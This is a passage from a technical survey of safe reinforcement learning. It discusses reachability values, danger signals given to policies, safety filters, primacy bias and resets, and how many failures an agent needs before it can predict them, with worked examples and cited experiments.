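and they note that the result can differ from the exact value. The track shows by how much. With $h=-1$ along the track and $+1$ at its end, a state $k$ steps before the failure gets the value $2\gamma^k-1$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, this is positive only for the last 68 steps. The entrance to a 200-step track gets $-0.73$ and counts as safe, which is the same mistake that the steps-to-cost model makes. With $\gamma=0.999$, the entrance gets $+0.64$ and the warning comes in time.

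Zhang and colleagues use the value to correct actions. The task policy proposes an action, and a filter network changes it as little as possible to keep the predicted peak harm below 0. If no action achieves this, the filter moves towards the least harmful one. They tested this on a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom that had to walk near a protected zone. The filtered robot stayed out of the zone in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80% for an unfiltered robot, and kept 97% of the unfiltered robot's reward. When they also pushed the robot, the filtered version stayed out in 85% of episodes, sometimes by falling away from the zone, compared with 22% for the unfiltered version. A simpler filter, built by hand from a reduced model of the robot, also reached 85% at its most cautious setting. It kept more of the reward than the filter network but did more harm in the episodes where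 every method failed.

The word "feasible" can refer to a given policy rather than the best one. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), a state is feasible if a given policy stays safe from there. The ledge is feasible in Zhang and colleagues' sense, but under this definition it is feasible for the careful policy and infeasible for the random one. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang (2024) argues that feasibility depends on the combination of state, constraint and policy, and treats the feasibility of states and of policies separately.

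A formula that looks like a reachability value can also describe the current policy. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) use a Bellman equation much like the one above, but the next action comes from the policy that the agent is learning. The resulting value identifies the states from which this policy stays safe, a set no larger than the set from which some policy could stay safe. They use the value to cap the expected reward, so a plan that becomes unsafe stops gaining credit. Their trained policies had an average cost of at most 0.03 per episode in each of 11 simulated tasks, even though an adversarial policy was disturbing the agent.

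If learning goes well, the two kinds of value can converge. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between finding the region where the current policy is safe and improving the policy. They increase reward inside the region and reduce danger outside it. They prove that the region never shrinks and that the policy converges to the best safe one. At the start of training, however, a random policy's region may be tiny while the best policy's region covers most of the map.

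Reachability methods also tend to need more information than a safety critic. The steps-to-cost model and the two critics need only each failure to be labelled. Rao and colleagues assume a continuous safety margin, such as a distance, which they list as a limitation because it is hard to specify in messy environments. A harm function that takes only the values $-1$ and $+1$, as in the ledge example, satisfies the equations, but it contains no information about which safe states are closer to a hazard.

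### Features and cost distributions

The agent can also learn about danger without passing a danger estimate to the policy. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train an *encoder*, a network that turns the state into a list of learned features called an embedding. Two training tasks shape the embedding. One is to predict the embedding of the next state, and the other is to predict a *feasibility score*,

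$$
F^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\max_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr],
$$

where $c$ is 1 for a harmful step and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma$ close to 1, this is the probability of at least one harmful step in the future. The policy receives the embedding, usually together with the original state, while the score serves only as a training target.

Cen and colleagues chose the maximum because it changes more smoothly than a total. If a car scrapes along a wall for five steps, the undiscounted total future cost is 5 just before the scrape and then drops by 1 at each step. The maximum stays at 1 until the scrape ends and then drops once, so the network has fewer changes to fit. They prove that the score is at least as smooth as the total cost along any recorded trajectory.

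In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, their method earned a reward of 12.7. Removing the feasibility task lowered the reward to 7.1 at a similar cost, while removing the task of predicting the next embedding lowered it only to 10.3. The reward was lowest, at 5.9, when the policy received the embedding alone, probably because the embedding had lost details the policy needed to reach its goal. The method's advantage over other embeddings was largest under strict cost limits and almost disappeared under loose ones.

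The score is defined for the current policy, but the off-policy version learns it from a replay buffer. The training target uses the next state from the recorded trajectory, and an earlier policy may have chosen the action that led there. In the ledge example, an even mixture of records would again give the mixture's risk rather than the current policy's. The on-policy version avoids this by computing the score from the current policy's own trajectories.

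*Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* (2025) splits what the agent observes into one representation for reward and another for cost, because hazards and goals can occur in endless combinations. The separate cost representation lets the agent recognise a familiar arrangement of hazards even when the goal is in a new place. The training is *contrastive*, meaning it pulls the representations of similar examples together and pushes others apart, guided by estimates of future reward and cost called Q-values. On a benchmark with fixed datasets, the method had almost no violations in more than half of the tasks, compared with a quarter for the best earlier method. Since it never has to explore, we can infer little from these results about an agent that starts from nothing.

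Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, predict how large the cost will be instead of when it will come. They define the cost distribution of a state by averaging over the current policy's actions:

$$
\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,P_c(\,\cdot\mid s,a).
$$

$P_c$ is the distribution of the cost of violations after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The method averages this cost over the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth, and adds a penalty based on that average to the loss that trains the agent's action values. In simulation, a car-like robot trained with the penalty reached its goal more often and collided less often than one trained without it.

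On the ledge, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of falls for both the random policy and the even mixture, so this measure would treat the two alike, although one falls twice as often. Enwerem and colleagues also estimate the distribution from stored experience, with a formula that pools the costs in a batch regardless of how similar the states were. The agent therefore learns something closer to the overall risk of its recent behaviour than to a warning about one particular place.

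### Does the steps-to-cost model describe the state?

Mani and colleagues call their representation "state-centric". Their example is driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, which they consider unsafe whatever policy the driver follows. They train the model on data from many policies so that it does not depend too closely on any one.

At the ledge, the model learns a risk of 0.125 for the next step if the buffer mixes the two policies evenly, and 0.0625 if three quarters of the recorded visits come from the careful policy. The ledge is the same in both cases, so the learned risk reflects the mixture of policies in the buffer. Mani and colleagues deliberately keep this dependence. Their buffer has a fixed size and discards the oldest data first, because records from very different policies would eventually make the model irrelevant to the current policy.

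The mixture also depends on which versions of the agent visit the state. If the agent becomes careful by avoiding ledges, the only records of the ledge come from its clumsy early period, and the model keeps predicting 0.25 until those records leave the buffer. After that, the model has no recent data about the ledge and has to extrapolate from similar states.

In the ledge example, the reachability value and the distance to the nearest hazard could fairly be called "state-centric", because both depend on the environment and on what the agent can do, but not on what it has done so far. The reachability value assumes the best possible policy, while the distance corresponds to a policy that tries to fail as fast as it can. The agent in Mani and colleagues' island experiment received such a distance. The full method replaces it with a learned model whose position between these two extremes shifts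 during training.

A danger signal learned from many past policies may be a better input than one tied to the current policy. In a test with CPO, Mani and colleagues found that a distribution for the current policy helped but a single likelihood of failure did not. The same kind of distribution, trained on trajectories from many past policies, gave the best results. They offer two reasons. Old data cover more of the state space, and a model trained on them changes less with each policy update, so the policy's input is more stable.

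The ledge example supports both explanations. Once the agent avoids ledges, its current trajectories contain no falls from them, while older ones still do. If half of the records are old, a sudden change in the policy moves the estimate only partway. But the third signal had both more data and a different mixture of behaviour, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A current-policy model trained on as many trajectories would show how much the extra data contribute, though collecting them would cause more failures. The comparison also left out a reachability value, which on the ledge would have stayed the same throughout training.

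## Why give the prediction to the policy as an input rather than as a penalty or a veto?

A danger signal has no effect until the learning algorithm uses it. Suppose the car approaches a narrow gap between a parked lorry and a row of cones, and its danger signal gives a 30% chance of a crash. The designer can subtract points based on that estimate, block the actions that lead into the gap, count the estimate towards a limit, or pass it to the policy as an extra input. Mani and colleagues pass it to the policy because they think the other uses tend to make agents too cautious to learn their task.

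### Four uses of the same warning

Write $d(s)$ for the estimated danger in state $s$.

| Use | What changes | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The reward falls from $r$ to $r-\lambda d(s)$ | The agent learns to stay away from places with a high estimate |
| Veto | Actions above a risk threshold become unavailable | The agent never tries those actions |
| Constraint | Expected total danger has to stay under a limit | The policy retreats from risk when the average is too high |
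| Input | The policy receives $s$ and $d(s)$ instead of $s$ alone | None directly |

A penalty lowers the car's reward for entering the gap even on drives where nothing goes wrong. If the weight $\lambda$ is large, the best policy under the new reward may avoid a gap that a careful driver could use. The agent can then do worse at its task even if it learns perfectly.

A veto, such as a safety critic's, stops the car from entering the gap, so the agent never learns what would have happened and may not correct an overestimate of the risk. But a veto need not harm the final policy. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if that action could take the agent to a state where failure may be unavoidable. They prove that an agent trained with such a filter never fails during training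 and can still match the best safe policy. In their simulated navigation tasks, filtered agents had no violations during training and finished with rewards at least as high as unfiltered agents did.

The proof assumes that the perfect filter exists before training begins and that every episode starts in a safe state. An agent without prior safety information has to learn its filter from failures, and a learned filter will sometimes block harmless actions and allow fatal ones.

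A constraint restricts the policy's average behaviour, so the car may still enter the gap occasionally. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) uses a danger signal in a constraint. The agent keeps a memory of unsafe states that the previous policy visited. It compares each new state with the most similar ones in memory, and the closer the match, the more it adds to the estimated cost. The algorithm must keep this larger cost under the limit. The weight on the extra cost falls when the estimates become too high, which is meant to prevent excessive caution. The method substantially reduced violations and performed the task about as well as existing algorithms.

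Giving the danger signal to the policy as an input leaves the rewards, the limit and the available actions unchanged. The policy learns from experience what to do when the estimated danger is 30%, which might be to slow down, go round, or continue. If the signal is always too high for a certain kind of gap, the policy can learn to give it less weight there.

These uses can be combined. Most of the algorithms that Mani and colleagues extend already have a constraint, and one has a veto. With the veto alone, the agent kept its costs lower than those of the other off-policy algorithm they tested but performed its task poorly. Adding the input helped it learn the task faster. They did not test one steps-to-cost model in turn as a penalty, a veto, a constraint and an input, so their case for the input rests on gains over existing algorithms and on an argument about how agents become too cautious.

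### How a few early accidents can end exploration

*Primacy bias* is the lasting effect of early experience on a learning agent's later behavior. An untrained agent fails often and receives heavy penalties. According to Mani and colleagues, it then overestimates danger everywhere, stops exploring, and so never collects the experience that would correct the estimate.

This can happen even if the agent's arithmetic is correct. Suppose an agent can cross an island along the shore. Arriving earns 1 point, falling into the water loses 4, and staying put earns nothing. The true chance of falling in is 10%, so a crossing is worth $0.9-0.4=0.5$ points on average. The agent estimates this chance as the share of its own crossings that ended in the water, and it keeps crossing as long as the share is at most 20%, above which crossing loses points on average.

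If its first accident comes on any of its first four crossings, the estimate is at least 25% and the agent stops for good. This happens to $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%, of agents. The others keep crossing, and most of them end up with an estimate close to 10%. If the penalty is 8 points instead, crossing is still worthwhile on average, but the agent stops once its estimate exceeds 11%. An accident on any of the first eight crossings is then enough to stop it, which happens to 57% of agents.

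Psychologists and economists call this the *hot stove effect*, after the cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, hot or cold. An agent that avoids whatever looks bad will discover when it has been too optimistic but not when it has been too pessimistic. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even if the learner only chooses the worse-looking option less often. An agent that still takes an occasional random step along the shore would therefore still be biased.

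In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) originally used the term "primacy bias" for a different fault, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In one experiment, they let an agent collect 100 steps of data with a simulated four-legged robot and updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. They then resumed normal training, but the agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

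In another experiment, an agent performed poorly because it updated its networks nine times per step. A new agent with random weights received the failing agent's replay buffer and quickly learned to run. The failing agent's data had been good enough, but its networks could no longer learn from it.

Mani and colleagues describe an agent whose data are poor because it has stopped exploring. This is different from being unable to learn from good data, although the two faults can occur together, since an agent that learns badly also collects worse data. The faults need different remedies. A fresh network would help an agent that cannot learn from good data, but it would do less for one whose data hardly include the goal.

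There is also evidence that agents often err in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two constrained algorithms, one of them CPO, with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes, and found that both consistently underestimated the cost during training. This happens because an algorithm that favors low-cost actions tends to pick those whose cost it has underestimated. For example, if two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, the lower of the two estimates is 0.75 on average.

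An agent can underestimate the danger of actions it favours while overestimating the danger of places it no longer visits. However, a cautious agent is not necessarily overestimating danger. Mani and colleagues show such overestimates directly only in an experiment on a small grid.

### Four small islands

The grid is *Island Navigation*, a task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems. A robot must reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water, which would destroy it. In Mani and colleagues' version, the agent receives an image of the whole grid and can move left, right, up or down. It earns a reward only for reaching the goal and receives a large penalty for entering the water. Either event ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps.

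Mani and colleagues made four maps with different starting points, goals and water cells, and used one at random in each episode to keep the agent from memorising a single route. They trained a *deep Q-network* (DQN), an agent whose network estimates the total future reward of each possible action, called its Q-value. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except when it explores at random.

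One DQN agent received only the image. The other also received its true *Manhattan distance* to the nearest water, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps needed to reach it. Both explored the islands at first, but the agent without the distance then assigned low Q-values to all states, even those far from water. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out, which was the closest it could get to standing still. It avoided the water but did not reach the goal consistently.

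The agent given its distance to the water learned low Q-values for cells one step away and high ones for cells three steps away. It kept exploring more of the island and eventually found the best route, probably because the distance let it attribute its repeated drownings to being one step from the water. This lesson holds on all four maps without making the interior look dangerous.

The experiment supports the idea that information about danger can prevent excessive caution, but Mani and colleagues gave the agent the correct distance from the first episode. That was when the agent had its first accidents and was most likely to become too cautious. A steps-to-cost model is close to random at that stage and must learn from those same accidents. The island result is therefore better read as an estimate of how much a perfect signal could help than as evidence that a learned one would.

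The freezing is not inevitable either. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, solved the original version of the task, which has a single map. The environment made the distance to the water available to them too, but neither could use it, and both entered the water more than 100 times. Rainbow also took random actions at a rate that fell only gradually over 900,000 of its million training steps, so it could not have settled near its starting position early in training. Such forced exploration is another way to overcome excessive caution, but it leads to more failures.

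### Stricter limits and fresh starts

Mani and colleagues report two more tests to support their argument. In the first, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom must turn a pen to a given orientation without dropping it. Dropping the pen adds a cost of 1, and the hand cannot pick it up again, so the cost limit is roughly the share of episodes in which a drop is acceptable.

Mani and colleagues trained CPO on this task with several cost limits. Lower limits led to fewer drops but more timid behaviour. At a limit of 0.01, or about one drop in a hundred episodes, the agent learned nothing about the task and the hand stopped moving. They attribute this to the heavy penalties early in training.

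A simpler explanation for this result is that keeping still may be a correct response to the limit rather than a sign that the agent overestimates danger. A hand that has not yet learned to turn a pen will drop it in far more than one episode in a hundred, so almost any practice breaks the limit. The danger input does not remove this conflict between practice and the limit. Mani and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 in their main experiments on this task, both with and without the input, because agents learned nothing at a limit of 0. In a separate comparison, stricter safety settings reduced task performance for every agent, including those with the input, although the input gave a better balance between safety and performance.

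The other test concerns the remedy Nikishin and colleagues propose for primacy bias. They periodically reset some or all of the agent's network layers to random weights but keep the replay buffer. The agent loses its habits and can relearn from everything in the buffer. On simulated control tasks, this raised the typical score of one standard algorithm from 501 to 656, and performance usually recovered within a few thousand steps of a reset.

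Those steps matter if failures are harmful. When Mani and colleagues reset a DQN agent in this way, it failed far more often than without resets and did not perform significantly better. A buffer with too few successes to learn from would explain the lack of improvement. They could have checked this by giving the cautious agent's buffer to a new agent, as Nikishin and colleagues did, but they don't report such a test.

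In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in three navigation tasks. Plain resets improved performance slightly but sharply increased the safety cost during training, because the agent forgot which states to avoid.

They also found a way around the problem by training two agents on a shared buffer and resetting them alternately. At each step, both agents propose an action, and the value and cost estimates of the agent that was reset less recently determine how likely each proposal is to be chosen. The newly reset agent therefore has little influence until it has relearned the task. This method gave better final performance than plain resets, at a much lower training cost. The tests of Mani and colleagues thus count against plain resets, but alternating resets remain an alternative to the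 danger input, and the two could be used together.

### The prediction contains nothing new

One objection to the danger input is that it adds no information about the agent's surroundings, because the steps-to-cost model computes it from the state, which the policy already receives. On the islands, for instance, the policy could in principle compute the distance to the water from the image.

The objection is correct about information, but a policy can perform badly for other reasons. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, separate these reasons for controllers that decide how a language model should respond. The same arithmetic applies to a car. Let $R$ be the average loss, so that lower is better. Then

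$$
R_{\text{learned}}-R_{\text{full}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{input}}-R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{rules}}-R_{\text{input}})}_{\text{limited rules}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{learned}}-R_{\text{rules}})}_{\text{imperfect training}} .
$$

$R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest loss possible with full knowledge of the situation, and $R_{\text{input}}$ is the lowest loss possible with the input the policy actually receives. $R_{\text{rules}}$ is the lowest loss that a network of the chosen size and shape can reach with that input, and $R_{\text{learned}}$ is the loss of the trained policy. Adding a danger estimate computed from the state doesn't change the gap between $R_{\text{full}}$ and $R_{\text{input}}$. It can reduce the gap between $R_{\text{input}}$ and $R_{\text{rules}}$, because a small network may be unable to compute the estimate itself. It can also reduce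 the gap between $R_{\text{rules}}$ and $R_{\text{learned}}$, because a network that is able to compute the estimate may still fail to learn how.

In the island experiment, for example, both agents could see the whole map, so the advantage of the agent that was also given the distance to the water must have come from easier learning or a simpler rule. A network that receives only the image has to discover from rare rewards and penalties that this distance matters, and compute it for four different maps.

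Ota, Oiki and colleagues (2020), in *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the general idea without any safety signal. They added 240 learned features to a robot's sensor readings, using a separate network trained alongside the policy to predict the next readings from the current ones and the action. The features contained no information beyond the readings and actions, but with one standard algorithm they raised the best average score of a simulated humanoid from 6,093 to 9,561, and that of a four-legged robot from 5,953 to 8,086.

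The extra capacity alone does not explain the gain. When Ota and colleagues enlarged the original networks for the four-legged robot to the same total number of weights, performance improved, but by less. When they kept the extra features but trained them only on the reward, performance was much worse. The prediction task therefore seems to have been essential. With another algorithm, however, the humanoid failed to learn with or without the extra features.

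The steps-to-cost model also gets frequent feedback on its predictions, since a single crash can provide labels for dozens of earlier states. The feasibility score of Cen and colleagues improved the reward in their navigation task, which suggests that predicting danger can produce useful features too.

For on-policy algorithms such as CPO, the prediction also gives the policy evidence from accidents that are no longer in its own training data, because the steps-to-cost model learns from older trajectories as well. This is new information about how the world works, though not about the current state.

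The objection still partly holds when an algorithm already computes the quantity. Mani and colleagues give this as the reason a single failure probability did not help CPO. New information isn't always useful either. SauteRL, one of the algorithms they tested, gives the policy its remaining cost budget, which depends on past costs as well as the present state. It kept costs low in the navigation tasks but not in the pen and driving tasks. Mani and colleagues suspect that the budget gives no warning in the latter tasks because it does not change until a failure has occurred.

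### An input forbids nothing

The other objection is that giving the policy a danger estimate does not guarantee safety. A policy that receives $s$ and $d(s)$ can still choose any action that was available before. It can ignore the estimate or use it to drive closer to the cones, just as a driver with accurate parking sensors can stop ten centimetres from a wall instead of fifty. Whether the agent uses the estimate to avoid accidents or to save time depends on the reward and the underlying constrained algorithm.

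A cost limit may even encourage the agent to use a danger signal to earn more reward rather than to reduce collisions. Suppose the limit allows an average of one collision per drive and the agent currently averages one. If the signal lets it drive faster with the same number of collisions, the algorithm won't favor a slower policy with fewer, because only reward counts once the limit is met.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya found a case in which the input increased both success and harm. They added it to TRPO-PID, an algorithm that continually adjusts its penalty for costs, and trained the agent on recorded traffic from the NuPlan dataset. The car reached its destination in 71% of scenarios, up from 52% without the input, but the average cost per scenario more than doubled, from 2.49 to 5.17. The car left the road in fewer scenarios, so the increase in cost probably came mostly from collisions.

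With CPO, the input had the opposite effect. On scenarios from another dataset, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the average cost fell from 2.00 to 1.52, but the success rate also fell, from 88% to 82%. Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that the input made CPO more conservative, although it was expected to reduce excessive caution. They suggest that CPO's strict limits on each update may interact badly with the predictions in complex traffic.

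The danger input therefore offers no guarantee comparable to the theorem for perfect filters. A designer who needs certain actions never to happen has to combine the input with something that can block them. An agent that starts without safety information would have to learn that blocking mechanism too, and the mechanism's early errors would cause additional failures.

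## How many failures does the agent need before it can predict them?

The steps-to-cost model is meant to prevent crashes but can learn only from crashes, so new evidence about danger arrives more slowly as the agent improves and crashes less often. A place where the agent has never crashed may be safe, or the agent may have been lucky there.

### What thirty safe visits prove

Suppose a car has passed through a junction $n$ times without crashing, and each pass had the same independent crash probability $p$. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

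$$
(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.
$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. After 30 clean passes, the bound is 9.5%, so the true crash rate could still be about one pass in ten. It takes 300 clean passes to lower the bound to 1% and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

Once crashes occur, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many there are. With $k$ crashes, the typical relative error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 50% after four crashes and 10% after a hundred.

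Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell once in every 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than it was trained on. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with the same confidence, took 510,000 episodes, enough for about five falls.

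Five failures are enough for a rough estimate of one number. A danger signal requires many such estimates, because a car can crash by braking late, by changing lanes without enough room, or by taking a bend too fast. If 50 such situations had nothing in common, the agent would need 250 crashes to get five in each, and more if some situations were rare. A network needs fewer if it can apply what it learns in one situation to another.

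### One crash, forty labels

With a horizon of 40 steps, a single crash can provide labels for 40 earlier states, but those labels share a cause. If the car hit a van because it steered badly 30 steps earlier, the labels on all the states in between reflect that one mistake.

Statisticians who survey people in clusters, such as households, use a formula for the number of independent observations that $m$ correlated ones are worth:

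$$
m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.
$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the 40 labels equivalent to only about eight independent observations. At 0.5 they are equivalent to about two, and at 0.9 to about 1.1. These values of $\rho$ are illustrative, since the real correlation depends on the task and on how far apart the states are.

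The extra labels still help, because they show the network what the same crash looked like 5, 15 and 30 steps before impact, which a single label at impact could not do. But they provide little evidence about how often a car in that position crashes. Similarly, thirty consecutive safe steps in an empty lane are, as evidence, closer to one safe visit than to thirty.

### Recent crashes or all crashes?

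Mani and colleagues train the agent's danger signal on a fixed-size buffer of recent data, a compromise between using only trajectories from the current policy and keeping all past ones. Trajectories from the current policy are relevant, but there are few of them, and the researchers point out that collecting enough to cover the state space would be slow and unsafe. For off-policy algorithms that update the policy at every step, it is hardly possible. Keeping all past trajectories gives the agent many more failures to learn from, but most of them come from policies it no longer follows.

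The best size for this buffer depends on how fast the agent improves. Suppose the crash rate at the junction starts at 20% and halves every 1,000 drives. After 3,000 drives, it is 2.5%. The agent now estimates it from the drives in its buffer:

| Drives kept | Expected crashes in the buffer | Expected estimate | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 62% |
| Last 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 26% |
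| All 3,000 | 253 | 8.4% | 6% |

The smallest buffer gives a nearly unbiased estimate that is too noisy to be useful, while the full record gives a precise estimate that is more than three times too high. The middle size has the smallest total error. If the agent improved faster, a smaller buffer would be better. Mani and colleagues do not compare buffer sizes, so their results do not show how close their choice is to the best one.

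### Borrowing failures from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues wanted to find the rare situations in which a trained agent fails, but the finished agent failed too rarely to provide training data for a predictor. They instead trained the predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. Such a predictor can overestimate how often the finished agent fails, but an estimate that is three times too high everywhere still ranks the situations correctly.

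Their predictor estimates the probability of failure from the starting situation $x$, such as the shape of the track, and a description $\theta$ of the agent. This description includes how far training had progressed and, for some agents, how much random exploration was added to the actions. They explain the idea with a simplified case in which the probability splits into two factors:

$$
f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta).
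$$

The factor $g$ describes how difficult the situation is, and $h$ describes how prone the agent is to failure. If an early agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, its data contain 100 times as many failures to learn $g$ from. An error in $h$ does not affect the ranking of situations.

The search for failures drew many starting situations at random and tested the agent on the one the predictor rated most dangerous. In a driving simulator, this method found a crash after a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The median speed-ups were 198-fold and 3,100-fold.

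Another method repeated the starting positions that had caused falls in training. It needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall in the humanoid, and for one of the five agents it never found any, because that agent had learned to handle those positions without becoming safe in general. A predictor that generalises from old failures was therefore much more useful than repeating the old starting positions.

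The method assumes that early agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. A beginner's crashes may be little help in predicting an expert's, for instance if only the expert drives fast enough to skid. Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor to evaluate finished agents, not to train policies. It rates a whole episode from its starting situation rather than rating each state along the way.

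Even so, the design suggests an alternative to discarding old data. Because the predictor receives $\theta$, it can learn from the failures of an earlier, less capable agent without predicting the same failure rate for the current one. The steps-to-cost model receives only the state, so it can't distinguish between the two agents.

### How long one danger model took to learn

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, report how fast such a model improves. Their method, ITES, has one policy that sets nearby subgoals and another that moves the robot towards them. Both policies use a *cost model*, which estimates the probability that a state is safe. A second network predicts how the robot will move, and the agent can use its predictions to check whether its actions lead somewhere unsafe.

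Before normal training begins, the agent takes 30,000 random steps to collect initial data for both networks. After these steps, the cost model identified 20 to 30% of the hazardous states in a C-shaped maze, where a four-legged robot incurs a cost at every step it spends too close to a wall. The model became competent after about 500,000 steps. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the random steps span at least 60 episodes and the 500,000 steps span at least 1,000.

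The finished agent still spent an average of 15 steps per episode in the unsafe zone. If earlier episodes were similar, the cost model had received data from roughly 15,000 unsafe steps by the time it was competent. That many failures may be acceptable when a failure means walking too close to a wall, but not when it means a crash.

The task was also easier than predicting steps to failure. The cost model only has to classify a position as safe or unsafe, the walls do not move, and the robot knows its coordinates, so the model is in effect learning a map. However, the model needed 500,000 steps to do well on data from a random policy, which may not have reached the far end of the maze. The figures come from one maze and one method, so they indicate an order of magnitude at most.

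### A hundred recorded violations

An agent with another source of knowledge about danger can manage with far fewer failures. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, consider an agent that learns from a fixed dataset with almost no violations. Such datasets are common where people stop a robot just before it hits something. The last recorded state is then labeled safe, even though the robot would have collided without the intervention. A learner that sees only safe labels treats that state like any other safe state.

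PROCO gives a large language model a written description of the task and its safety rule, and the language model writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. PROCO then tests the function on safe data and up to 100 recorded unsafe transitions, each a single step. The function must flag every unsafe transition and a share of the safe data that is neither too large nor too small. If it fails, the language model receives feedback and tries again.

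A hundred examples of violations are much more useful for testing a learned function than for training it. If the examples are independent and the function flags all of them on the first attempt, the $3/n$ rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3% on the share of similar violations it misses. Repeated attempts on the same examples weaken this bound because the function can then be fitted to them.

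PROCO also learns a model of the dynamics from the recorded data. It simulates short trajectories from recorded states, marks violations with the new cost function, and keeps the trajectories that contain at least one. It uses these to train a reachability value, which can identify states where failure is already unavoidable.

Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 simulated tasks after removing all violations from the training data. FISOR, the offline reachability method described earlier, met the safety threshold on none of the tasks by itself and on 15 with PROCO added. Adding PROCO reduced its average cost from 10.7 times the threshold to 0.6 times. It also reduced average reward from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale set by the dataset's worst and best returns, so the agents became safer partly by achieving less.

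When the researchers put violations back into the dataset, PROCO remained much safer than FISOR alone as long as violations were scarce. Once all of them were back, adding PROCO only traded some reward for some safety. The written rule had therefore taken the place of many failures in the data. An agent without prior safety information has no such rule, so its dynamics model would have to start from the agent's own first crashes.

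### Can the first failures be avoided?

Two theoretical results help to answer this, although neither describes a simulated car directly.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that must cope with any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The environment never resets, and some events may be irreversible. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value achievable from its current position. This standard is modest because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

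The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum, as it would if rewards stayed near the maximum forever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following some computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$. The theorem therefore implies that the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

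The proof depends on the agent having to keep trying everything. Suppose it gives up on some sequence of actions after ten attempts. In some possible environment that looks identical so far, the eleventh attempt leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that must be optimal in every environment therefore has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 300 attempts is 5%, and this chance tends to 0 as the attempts continue.

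A slightly weaker theorem holds for agents whose gap to the best value only has to vanish on average. For these agents, the event happens or becomes inaccessible in situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The theorem rules out an agent that explores enough to be optimal everywhere and still avoids a disaster that always remains within reach. It gives no timescale, and it does not apply to an agent that accepts the risk of missing something better. Such an agent can stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues regard as reasonable in a dangerous world. The theorem also does not apply to a car in a simulator, because the simulator resets the car after each crash.

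*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines what changes when the agent can ask a mentor for help. At each of $T$ steps, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns which action the mentor would take, and that action is carried out. Each action's payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent never observes these payoffs. The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all $T$ steps without catastrophe, and the agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own.

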